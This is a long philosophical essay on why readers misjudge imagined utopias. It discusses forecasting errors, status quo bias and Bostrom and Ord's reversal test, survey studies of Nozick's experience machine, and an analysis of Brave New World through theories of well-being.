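If readers overestimate how much strange or unpleasant features would bother a society's residents, they will do so whether the society as a whole is good or bad. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 5 is neutral, life feels like an 8 in one unfamiliar city and a 4 in another. A reader who subtracts 4 points from each because it is strange will imagine a 4 and a 0. The reader will dislike both cities, so disliking a city doesn't help them tell whether it is good or bad.

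The reader has still ranked the two cities correctly. Comparing two unfamiliar societies may therefore be more reliable than comparing either one with home, as long as they are about equally strange. If the better city is much stranger, the reader may get the order wrong as well.

Readers can make the opposite mistake about attractive features. The Happier Lives Institute cites a study of kidney patients who expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 in the year after a transplant. Their own ratings afterwards showed a rise of 15. A reader could similarly overestimate how much happier people would be in a city without work or illness. But Gilbert and colleagues found that people made much larger errors about bad events than about good ones, so a world with as many unfamiliar losses as unfamiliar pleasures will probably seem worse to readers than it would feel to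 live in.

These studies all concern how happy people feel or how satisfied they are with their lives. Riis and colleagues point out that people also value meaning, achievement and identity, and that a healthy person may fear illness for what it would do to these. The residents of a future city might get used to having no say in how it is run and be in a good mood most days. Their contentment might then be an *adaptive preference*, one they formed by adjusting to limited options. A reader who objected that the residents would be miserable should drop that objection, but could still object that nobody asks them what they want.

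## Is dislike of radical change just a preference for the familiar?

Even readers who could predict perfectly how life in an imagined future would feel might prefer the present. Their preference may be reasonable, or it may be *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the present state. If it is bias, their dislike of the imagined future is weaker evidence against that future than it seems.

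### The experiments

The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave people several hypothetical choices. In one, a national safety commission had to divide its budget between research on cars and research on highways. Some participants saw four possible splits. Others saw the same four but read that the commission already used one of them. Across six such questions, participants chose 14 of the 24 options significantly more often when the option was the status quo than when another option was.

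The original study was small. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, estimate that it had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it found. They repeated two of its questions with 311 Americans recruited online, then asked another 316 the same two questions and two more. The odds of choosing each split of the safety budget were more than twice as high when it was the status quo as when it was an alternative. They also found the bias in questions about job offers and, less strongly, investments, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car.

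Xiao and colleagues suggest that people already know which colours they like, and that changing a colour is very easy and has a predictable result. An imagined society is more like the job offers, because readers know little about it and moving there would be hard. This makes them more likely to favour the status quo, but it also makes it harder to tell whether they are biased or sensibly cautious.

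The preference also appears outside hypothetical choices. In a 1991 survey, two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's service.

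Some of the dislike of radical change may be attachment to what we already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded students with either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, chosen at random, then offered to swap them. About half the students should have received the gift they liked less, but about 90% kept what they had. In a related experiment, Kahneman and two colleagues found that people who owned a mug wanted about $7 for it, while people without one would pay only about $3. Bostrom and Ord point out that students might have grown fond of their mugs, and it is not a mistake to keep a mug one is fond of. But that fondness doesn't show that the mug is better than the chocolate, just as a reader's fondness for their own century doesn't show that it is better than another.

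The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall, whose research Xiao and colleagues review, argue that people often assume without thinking that whatever exists is good, and that whatever has existed for a long time is even better. This assumption has some basis, because a custom that has lasted for centuries is one a society can survive with, whereas nobody has tried the customs of an invented society. But survival is weak evidence that a custom is good, since slavery lasted for thousands of years.

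The options in these studies were all tolerable. The results don't show that the bias can make a wonderful option seem horrible, so they explain a mild preference for the present better than they explain revulsion at an imagined future. But the effect might be larger when the options differ more. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, an experimental paper, suggests that dissimilarity between options may be an important cause of the bias, and a utopia is usually very different from the present.

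### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wrote about proposals to raise human intelligence by some safe method, such as genetic engineering. Many people expect this to have bad consequences overall, and Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to check whether status quo bias was responsible. Their *reversal test* has the following steps:

1. Someone judges that raising some quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
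2. The same person judges that lowering it would also have bad consequences overall.
3. This person must therefore think that the present level is a *local optimum*, which means that a small change in either direction would make things worse.
4. The quantity could have many different levels, and very few of them are local optima.
5. Without some special reason, it is therefore unlikely that the present level happens to be one.
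6. The person should give such a reason. If they can't, we have grounds to suspect status quo bias.

The test does not establish that raising intelligence would be good. What it shows also depends on how the present level came about. If someone has spent an hour adjusting a thermostat, its setting is probably close to the best one, even though most possible settings are not.

We can apply the test to human lifespan. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that a much longer life might be worth less because its end would seem too distant to think about. It then asked whether lives were already too long, and whether people should reverse some of the last century's gains if they could. The Council said it would not favour this, but also denied that the present average lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord think the Council should have argued for its position.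 If both longer and shorter lives would be worse, the current lifespan happens to be about right. Yet American life expectancy rose by thirty years during the twentieth century, so someone with the same attitude in 1900 would have thought that a much shorter lifespan was about right.

Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes. Suppose there is one best lifespan, and every year above or below it makes a life worse by the same amount. Someone who prefers living 80 years to living 79 or 81 must think the best lifespan is between 79.5 and 80.5 years, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But someone who prefers 80 years to 40 or 120 need only think the best is between 60 and 100. Utopias usually involve very large changes.

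### Reasons to stay put

Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of reason that could justify keeping a quantity at its present level. One is that natural selection may have brought it close to the best level. People whose hearts were much too big or too small for their bodies would have been less likely to survive, so the average ratio of heart size to body size is probably about right. But a taste for sugar that helped our ancestors avoid starvation now makes people ill. Our ancestors might also have benefited from larger brains if they had had enough food to support them. And evolution favours whatever helps people reproduce, whether or not it makes their lives go well.

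*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), a short essay that questions Bostrom and Ord's approach, suggests that inclinations such as status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value. This is plausible, but Bostrom and Ord's replies about evolution apply here too. A dislike of change may have helped people survive in small groups without being a good guide to whether an unfamiliar society would improve its members' lives.

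Change also has transition costs. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than the units Americans use, but switching might cost more than it is worth. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles without any obvious benefit. Much longer lives might require new pension systems and careers. However, a society pays these costs once, while the benefits can be permanent. Transition costs matter when people decide whether to create a future, but they are no reason to think life in that future would be bad.

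Another reason to resist change is that it might go badly wrong. Bostrom and Ord reply that it might also go much better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, doubts that the change would have made them happier. He cites evidence that people in pre-industrial groups are at least as happy as people in modern industrial societies.

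Finally, on some moral views, we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but have no general reason to create new people with better lives. A change so radical that it turned someone into a different person might then be bad for the person who existed before. Bostrom and Ord compare this with growing up, which also changes children profoundly, though nobody thinks it is bad for them. Someone who holds such a view can refuse to bring about a future with different people and still agree that those people would have better lives than ours.

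### The poisoned water supply

Judging these reasons also requires intuition, which status quo bias could affect. Bostrom and Ord therefore propose a *double reversal test*, which they introduce with a story. A poison that will slightly damage everyone's brain gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. It seems obvious that people should have the therapy.

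Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add more poison to the water to prevent this. If it is good for people to have both the therapy and clean water, then it would also have been good to have the therapy if nobody had poisoned the water.

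The story separates two meanings of "status quo". It can mean the present level of intelligence, which the therapy preserves at first, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which later makes people more intelligent. A similar case can be made for lifespan. If pollution shortened people's lives, a treatment that slowed ageing could compensate. Once the pollution cleared, people would live longer than before, and it would be strange for them to take up heavy smoking to bring their lifespan back down.

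Bostrom and Ord say that the double test already accounts for transition costs and the other three kinds of reason. The philosopher Christian Weidemann criticised the test in 2009, and its treatment of transition costs is open to challenge. In a town with clean water, raising intelligence requires a therapy, while staying at the present level requires no action. When the poison is disappearing, intelligence rises without intervention, and staying at the present level requires more poison. Someone who thought that extra intelligence would make no difference to society could therefore reasonably refuse both the therapy and the poison.

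But someone who thinks higher intelligence would be a disaster can't explain their answers this way, because preventing a disaster would be worth some trouble. So the double test is better at exposing exaggerated objections than mild ones. It has had little use so far. In 2016, Clarke wrote that no philosopher seemed to have applied it in print.

### Who has to justify what

Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord need to clarify the burden of proof their test imposes, that they overlook one way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. The size of the burden matters because hardly anyone could prove that the present level of something is exactly the best one, but an opponent of change may only need some reason to think it is better than the proposed alternative. People also sometimes have good reasons they can't put into words, as when native speakers recognise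 a grammatical mistake without knowing the rule. So being unable to explain a preference for the status quo is evidence of bias but doesn't prove it.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a harsher objection about the burden of proof in 2007, comparing Bostrom and Ord's argument to creationists' complaint that biologists can't give an absolute proof of evolution. Clarke thinks the comparison fails because there is overwhelming evidence for evolution but no similarly strong evidence against enhancing intelligence.

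Another objection, also associated with Nordmann, is that the test treats people as sets of parameters that can be adjusted separately. A person who became far more intelligent might want different friends, work and ambitions, so it would be misleading to imagine the same person with one number changed. Bostrom and Ord can reply that they ask about the overall consequences of a change, including its effects on everything else. This answers the objection in principle, but people applying the test would have to predict all those effects, and they may picture only the one change.

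People can also be biased in favour of change. *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science* (Hofmann 2020) contrasts the two biases, and Bostrom and Ord accept that their opponents could accuse them of favouring the new. The reasoning behind the reversal test would count against someone who welcomed both an increase and a decrease in some trait, since few levels of a trait are worse than the levels on both sides of them. But most enthusiasts want a change in only one direction, so the test can't be used to check their enthusiasm.

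### Keeping what already exists

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small German town that had to move because of a mining project. The authorities offered to pay for a new town and gave the residents several plans. The residents chose one much like the old town, whose intricate layout had developed over centuries. The plan was probably inefficient, but the residents may have had a good reason to care about the streets they already had.

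The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. On this view, someone who could destroy the *Mona Lisa* and replace it with a slightly better painting has a reason not to. Likewise, the German townspeople would have had a reason to save their old town, though not necessarily to copy it.

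In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Nebel compares Cohen's principle to love. In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children. Job still has reason to regret losing his first children, however wonderful the new ones are. Similarly, someone who would exchange any valuable thing for a slightly better one cares about its value but not about the thing itself.

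Nebel uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the preference is justified. He argues that if Cohen's principle is true, this tendency is sometimes fully rational. An opponent of cognitive enhancement could then pass the reversal test by saying that a change in either direction would damage something valuable, such as our existing way of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue because the reasons for enhancement might still be stronger. He doesn't offer a new argument for Cohen's principle.

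The principle also doesn't cover every feature of the status quo. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, changing all the signs and giving every driver the memories they would need. Many people would see no reason to keep driving on the left just because Britain does so now. Cohen's kind of reason for preserving things doesn't apply to injustice or harm either. Nebel borrows Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had the pyramids but also slavery. Nebel thinks injustice and harm usually matter more than preservation, and warns that people may use the principle to rationalise a preference they already had.

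Dale Dorsey thinks that whether one life is better for someone than another shouldn't depend on which life is more likely to happen. His example is Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer, failed, and then changed her preferences to favor being a painter. Dorsey denies that this preference makes a painter's life better for her. Nebel replies that the best choice often does depend on what is already the case, because that affects how hard it is to change. He also thinks that a person's present attachments can affect which life is better for them. If so, a reader's attachments may bear on whether a utopia would be better for that reader, but not on whether it is better for people born there.

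Cohen's principle gives us a reason to stay where we are, but it doesn't show that another society is worse. Bellamy's Bostonians would have the same kind of reason to keep their Boston and refuse ours. If the two reasons are equally good, neither group's reluctance to move shows which society is better. Someone comparing possible societies in 2300 also can't choose to preserve the present, because much of what we now value will have disappeared by then whatever we do.

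### Testing a whole utopia

The reversal test applies to a quantity that can go up or down, but a utopia differs from our world in many linked ways. Bellamy's Boston, for example, has nationalised industry and retirement at forty-five. Suppose the Boston of 1889 scores 50 out of 100 for how good a society it is. Introducing early retirement alone lowers the score to 40, because too few people are left to do the work. Nationalising industry alone lowers it to 45, because people spend decades in jobs that efficient planning has made unnecessary. Doing both raises it to 70. A reader would then be right to reject either change alone but wrong to reject the combination. Changes that would each be an improvement alone can also make a society worse when combined, as in Bostrom's comparison of utopias to plastic surgery.

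Reversing every feature of a utopia at once doesn't help. If the utopia differs from our world in twenty respects, and each could have changed in the opposite direction instead, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations of changes. A reader who dislikes both the utopia and its exact opposite has rejected only two of these, which is little evidence that they think the present is best.

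A reader can still apply the test to particular complaints about a utopia.

| Complaint about Bellamy's Boston | Can the reversal test examine it? |
| --- | --- |
| People retire too early | Yes, by asking whether retiring later than we do would also be bad |
| Incomes are too equal | Yes, by asking whether greater inequality than ours would also be bad |
| The residents must be secretly unhappy | No, because this is a prediction about how the arrangements would work |
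| It is wrong to make people work for the state | No, if the objection is to compulsion itself rather than its consequences |
| I would lose the city I love | No, because this is a reason not to move and may be a good one |

Someone who dislikes changes in both directions may have a good reason. They might argue, for example, that people have already adjusted the retirement age by trial and error. But if they can only say that the alternatives seem strange, their complaint is poor evidence against Boston.

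Morris's complaint about great cities would have passed the test. It applied to the London of 1889 as well as to Bellamy's Boston, so he was not defending the city he knew. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass in the same way. Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get, and he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. Morris and Sandel may still be wrong, but these objections don't look like preferences for the status quo.

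To examine a utopia as a whole, a reader can change the starting point instead. They can imagine that they have always lived in Bellamy's Boston and are offered a permanent move to our world, with its unequal incomes and insecure jobs. If they think they would refuse, but would also refuse to move from our world to Boston, at least part of their reluctance depends on where they start. If they would gladly leave Boston for our world, their dislike of Boston is probably not just a preference for the familiar. Philosophers have tried a similar swap with Nozick's experience machine. But this method depends on how well readers can imagine a lifetime in Boston, including the friends they would leave behind. A reader who pictures arriving there with their present habits hasn't changed the starting point.

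## Why do people refuse a perfect simulated life?

The experience machine is probably the best-known thought experiment about happiness. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines that scientists could stimulate your brain so that you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were really floating in a tank. You would choose your experiences beforehand from a large library, and once inside, you wouldn't know you were in a machine. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside and look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life. In several surveys about the machine, researchers have tried changing the starting point.

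Nozick thinks people would refuse a perfect simulated life for three reasons. They want to do things rather than merely seem to do them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone floating in a tank is an "indeterminate blob." Many also want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans can make.

Nozick also imagined a transformation machine, which would turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a result machine, which would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. He found these disturbing too, because the machines would be living people's lives for them. But he was relying on his own reaction and assuming that readers would share it, and surveys testing this only began to appear around 2010.

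### The argument

Nozick's case is usually a weapon against *hedonism*, the view that how good a life is for the person living it depends only on its pleasures and pains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* says the most convincing version of the argument is an inference to the best explanation. It has the following steps:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life outside it.
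2. Most people would still refuse to plug in.
3. The best explanation is that they care about something besides how life feels, such as contact with reality.
4. The best explanation for so many people caring about this for its own sake is that it really does make their lives better.
5. So hedonism is false.

Surveys can test the second step directly, and they can test the third by varying the case. They can't establish the fourth, because a preference can be common without being correct.

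The third step is harder to test than it looks, because Nozick asks what people would choose, and people don't choose only for their own good. If a mother refused the machine for her children's sake while believing that her own life would be better inside it, her refusal would not be evidence against hedonism.

### Distrust of the machine

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) surveyed four classes of first-year philosophy and marketing students. Each student read one of seven versions of the thought experiment. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own version, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

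Weijers also asked the students to explain their answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some said that they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had said to set this aside. Philosophers also reject parts of the description. Ben Bramble objected in 2016 that artificial intelligence was too primitive to provide the pleasures of love and friendship, but the machine in the story provides them perfectly.

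Distrust doesn't seem to explain most of the refusals. Even if every student who rejected part of the description had chosen the machine instead, about 55% of the 79 would still have refused. But people don't always know why they made a choice, and a student who wrote "I want a real life" may also have been afraid of the tank. *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) suggests that risk aversion may influence these decisions too. People could naturally hesitate over an irreversible choice even after reading that the machine always works.

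Weijers attributed another 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, including those from people who called the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. But it also suggests that some readers may have *The Matrix* in mind, in which case they may be objecting to enslavement by machines rather than to simulation.

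### Starting inside the machine

According to the EA Forum's *Reversal test*, the legal scholar Adam Kolber and the philosopher Joshua Greene each suggested asking people whether they would *leave* a machine they were already in. Someone who refuses to enter because reality matters to them should also want to leave.

In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates whether they would leave a simulated life. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the scenario, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Among students who read nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality. Only 13% did so among those who read that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% did among those who read that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

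The prison result alone is weak evidence against Nozick's argument, because someone can value reality and still prefer a simulation to prison. The Monaco result is more surprising. Leaving the machine would have given those students both reality and great wealth, but half of them said they would stay. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias.

Each group had only 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one person. De Brigard also did not ask any of his students Nozick's original question, so the comparison with Weijers's 84% is between different people in different countries. But other tests have given similar results. When De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life the students had known, 59% chose to stay, and 71% did so in a comparable test by the philosopher Basil Smith on a more varied group of people in two countries.

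Smith doubts that these people were biased. Leaving the machine meant losing everyone they knew, and refusing to do that may be rational, as Cohen's defence of keeping existing valuable things would suggest. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 Americans recruited online whether entering a machine permanently would be the best thing for them, and 42% said yes. Another 101 read the same case but were also told that their family and friends had all decided to enter machines of their own, and 68% said yes.

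Weijers concludes that other people matter more to us than reality does. That is plausible, but participants may also have taken their families' decision as a recommendation. In either case, many of those who refused the first machine probably did so because they had friends outside, not because they objected to simulation itself. They had much less reason to stay once those friends were gone.

### Choosing for a stranger

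Familiarity favours reality in Nozick's version and the machine in De Brigard's. In his earlier study, Weijers tried to make it favour neither. His students read about a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and won't remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring his family and friends and assuming that the machine always works.

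In this version, 55% of 77 students said Boris should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's. Weijers concludes that the case is not strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

It isn't clear how much of this change is due to removing the status quo. In an earlier run of the experiment, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had spent half his life in it, compared with 48% of 93 when he had always lived in reality. The later run doesn't seem to have repeated this difference. Choosing for somebody else and reading a clearer description of the machine may have mattered more.

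The philosopher Richard Rowland argues that Weijers's result is compatible with valuing reality. Boris's life in the machine is vastly more enjoyable, so someone could value reality but think that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time, 73 of them (90%) said that Boris should choose reality.

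One objection is that Rowland didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. He replies that he asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 participants said that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris gives up nothing by living the real life in this version. Someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should still choose the real life, because Boris loses nothing if hedonism is true and gains something if it is false. So the 90% could include people who think that reality almost certainly doesn't matter. But most of Rowland's participants said in their explanations that reality matters in itself, which is better evidence than the percentage.

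### A pill instead of a machine

In 2018, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. Only 29% of their participants would enter the machine, but 53% would take the pill. This might suggest that people dislike tanks and electrodes more than they dislike artificial happiness.

But Hindriks and Douven's pill differs from the experience machine in two ways. It is more familiar, and it leaves people in the real world, with real friends and real work, and alters only how they feel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats it as a different thought experiment, about whether feelings should suit the situation. To measure the effect of familiarity alone, researchers would need a pill that produced the same complete simulation as the machine.

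A little other evidence suggests that familiarity matters. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) found that people with more interest in virtual reality were more willing to enter a machine, as were people who had recently felt depressed. However, he described his approach as "fishing" because he tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests.

### Are philosophers better judges?

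Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. According to the *expertise defence*, their mistakes don't discredit philosophers' intuitions, because philosophers have spent years learning to think about such cases. In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) point out that the defence makes a factual claim about what philosophical training does, and they challenge that claim using psychological research on expertise. One reason for doubt is that philosophers who are wrong about the experience machine may never find out, whereas chess players find out about bad judgements by losing games.

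Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people read moral cases affects their judgements. The order affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to correct intuitions by checking them against principles, since the order of the cases may have influenced the principles too.

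A second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), compared hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy to academics from other fields. In some cases, a runaway trolley would kill five people unless someone diverted it towards one person or pushed one person into its path. Others described the same outcomes of a disease either as lives saved or as deaths. Both the order of the cases and their wording affected the philosophers' judgments, and no less than they affected the other academics'. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among those who said they had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

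Those studies did not include the experience machine. Guido Löhr tested philosophers on several versions of it and presents the results as evidence against the defence in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions than other people's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had misimagined the case. For example, one philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son".

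Philosophical training may still help with other tasks. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes research in which philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing irrelevant associations of words, though they were no less prone to a closely related bias. Philosophers may also have a disadvantage with this thought experiment, because many of them first met it in a textbook that presented one answer as correct. Weijers lists 28 authors who treat it as a successful refutation of hedonism, but their judgements are not all independent.

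### One version or several

The table compares what people chose with what they would choose if they cared only about how a life feels and accepted everything in the description.

| Version | Choice if only feelings matter | Share who chose reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nozick's original | Machine | 84% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison | Machine | 13% |
| Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco | Probably reality | 50% |
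| For yourself, with family and friends outside | Machine | 58% |
| For yourself, with family and friends in their own machines | Machine | 32% |
| For Boris, who would be much happier in the machine | Machine | 45% |
| For Boris, who would be equally happy either way | Either | 90% |

The participants and the wording differ from row to row, so small differences mean little. The large differences are what we would expect if most people give some weight to pleasure, to the people they know and to reality, and trade these off against each other. They don't fit the idea that people care only about feelings, or that people will choose reality whatever they must give up. *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being* (2018), published in *Utilitas*, makes a similar proposal, treating the answers as calculations about trade-offs rather than direct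 intuitions about what is valuable.

Researchers can also ask people whether somebody has a good life without mentioning a machine. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) found that whether ordinary people described someone as "happy", "doing well" or having a "good life" depended far more on that person's state of mind than on their outward conditions. This doesn't show that reality is worthless, but it suggests that people give it less weight when judging a life than we would expect from the 84% who refused Nozick's machine.

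Refusing the original machine is weak evidence that someone values reality for itself, because distrust, duty or attachment to friends could also lead them to refuse. Suppose 90% of people who value reality would refuse, and so would 60% of people who don't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a refusal raises the probability that a person values reality from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose someone chooses reality in every version, including those that rule out a breakdown, remove their friends or concern a stranger. If half of those who value reality would do this but only a tenth of the others would, the ratio is 5, and the probability rises from 50% to 83%. These figures are illustrative, and Weijers's surveys can't be used to estimate the real ones because each student answered only one version.

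## Does Brave New World show that a happy managed society is bad?

*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) depicts a society whose rulers have made almost everyone content without giving them a choice. Unlike the person in Nozick's thought experiment, who can choose a pleasant simulated life, its citizens live in the real world. Most readers find this society horrible, and people who distrust mood-altering drugs, biotechnology or government planning often cite the novel as a warning.

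The story takes place mostly in London, in the year 632 "After Ford", under a World State that values stability above almost everything else. Nobody has parents. Technicians grow embryos in bottles and divide them into castes, from the Alphas, who do the intellectual work, to the Epsilons, who do the most menial. They deprive lower-caste embryos of oxygen to stunt their brains and bodies, and split single eggs into as many as ninety-six identical twins, who can staff a small factory. They also start training people's likes and dislikes before birth, which the novel calls *conditioning*. Embryos who will work in the tropics get harmful X-rays whenever they are cool, so they come to hate the cold. The head of the hatchery tells his students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

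In Brave New World, lower-caste adults do seven and a half hours of easy work a day, then have games, casual sex and "feelies", films that the audience can feel. When anything upsets them, they take a drug called soma. People stay youthful into their sixties and are on soma when they die. The government has abolished marriage and the family, locked away Shakespeare and the Bible, and stopped all science that doesn't solve an immediate problem. It sends people who are too independent for this life to islands, where they live with others like them.

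John, known as the Savage, grew up on a reservation among Native Americans and knows Shakespeare by heart. After police arrest him for throwing away hospital workers' soma rations, he argues with Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe. Mond agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies and admits that he sometimes regrets giving up physics. But he says that tragedies need social instability and that free inquiry threatens stability, so a society must give up both to be happy. The Savage objects that life in the World State demands too little sacrifice. He wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that the Savage is claiming the right to be unhappy, which includes the right to have syphilis, too little to eat and unspeakable pain. The Savage says he claims all of these rights.

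### From one society to all of them

Readers often take something like the following argument from the novel:

1. The people of the World State are content.
2. The World State is a bad society.
3. So contentment is not enough to make a society good.
4. So happy managed societies are bad.

Here a "managed" society is one whose rulers deliberately shape people's lives and wants to keep them content.

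The first two claims do support the third, because the World State, like the council town, is a counterexample to the principle that contentment is always enough. *Otto Neurath's Scientific Utopianism Revisited* treats dystopian novels in general as arguments of this kind, in which a reader discovers that some claims cannot all be true. Here the claims are that contentment is always enough, that the World State is possible, that its people would be content, and that it would be bad. The reader has to give up at least one, but can choose which. Most readers give up the claim that contentment is always enough, while Mond would give up the claim that the World State would be bad.

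A reader could also deny that these people are content. Bernard Marx, an Alpha, is lonely and resentful. His friend Helmholtz Watson is tired of writing slogans and wants to write something meaningful. The hospital workers riot when they lose their soma, and the police calm them with more of it and a recorded speech. But this defends the principle only against the novel as written. Huxley could have left out Bernard and the riot, and if the reader would still judge the World State bad, the third claim holds.

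The third claim gives little support to the fourth, because the World State has many other features that could make it bad by themselves, including brain damage, castes that look hereditary, censorship and the loss of every family tie. Suppose 99% of readers would dislike the World State if it is bad in itself for rulers to manage people's happiness. If such management is harmless, 97% would still dislike it, because the damaged embryos are enough to put them off. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.02, so a reader's horror raises the probability that managed happiness is bad from 50% to only 50.5%. These figures are invented, but with any realistic ones the probability would still change very little.

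### Changing one feature at a time

The Savage himself begins to vary the case by asking whether happiness has to be quite as bad as the identical twins, and why the government doesn't make everybody a top-level Alpha.

Whether a change like this would be good for people depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in sorting the answers into three groups. Hedonism is one. *Desire theorists* think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. *Objective-list theorists* think some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them.

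Suppose that Mond makes the following changes one at a time and that everyone stays exactly as happy as before.

| Change to the World State | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technicians stop stunting embryos | No better | Better only if people now want more and get it | Better, because people can understand and achieve more |
| Everyone shares the dull work, and there are no castes | No better | Better for those who wanted other work | Better if wider achievement or equal standing is on the list |
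| The government tells people how it has conditioned them | No better | Better for those who wanted the truth | Better, because knowledge is usually on the list |
| Art and science become legal | No better | Better for the few who want them | Better for those who take them up |
| Anyone may leave | No better | Better for those who want to go | Better if freedom is on the list |

A reader who thinks any of these changes would improve people's lives without changing how happy they are has a reason to doubt hedonism. But as with Rowland's version of the experience machine, even someone almost sure of hedonism might prefer changes that don't reduce happiness.

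Hedonism faces a harder test if some castes are happier than others. Mond says that the lower castes are happier than the Alphas. If he is right, simple hedonism implies that stunting an embryo benefits it, and that the technicians should probably stunt more of them. Many people would find this impossible to accept. A hedonist can reply that they are thinking of real brain damage, which usually brings frustration and pain. John Stuart Mill, a hedonist of a kind, thought that some pleasures are of much higher quality than others. On his view, an Epsilon could lose more by missing the higher pleasures than he gains in contentment. But it isn't clear that someone who ranks pleasures this way still thinks that only pleasure matters.

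Simple desire theories have a similar difficulty. They seem to imply that an Epsilon has a better life than Helmholtz, because the Epsilon gets nearly everything he wants and Helmholtz doesn't. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This helps with a conditioned Alpha, who might want something else after learning how the hatchery works, but less with an Epsilon, who couldn't understand the information.

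Objective-list theories most directly explain what is wrong with the World State, since its people lack most of what is usually on the list. Their defenders still have to explain why *Othello* would be good for someone who is bored by it. Many would say that a person benefits from such works only by appreciating them.

These theories are about how well lives go, which is only part of what makes a society good. Someone could believe that an Epsilon's life is pleasant and goes well for him, and still think the technicians wronged him by damaging his brain. So a hedonist about well-being can consistently condemn the World State.

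After all five changes, people are healthy and clever, know how their society works, and are free to read Shakespeare and to leave. The government still plans their work, supplies a harmless drug and raises their children. Some readers would no longer object. Others might object to the absence of families, or to officials deciding what children will grow up to want. These objections are more useful than horror at the original because they help us identify which kind of managed society would be bad.

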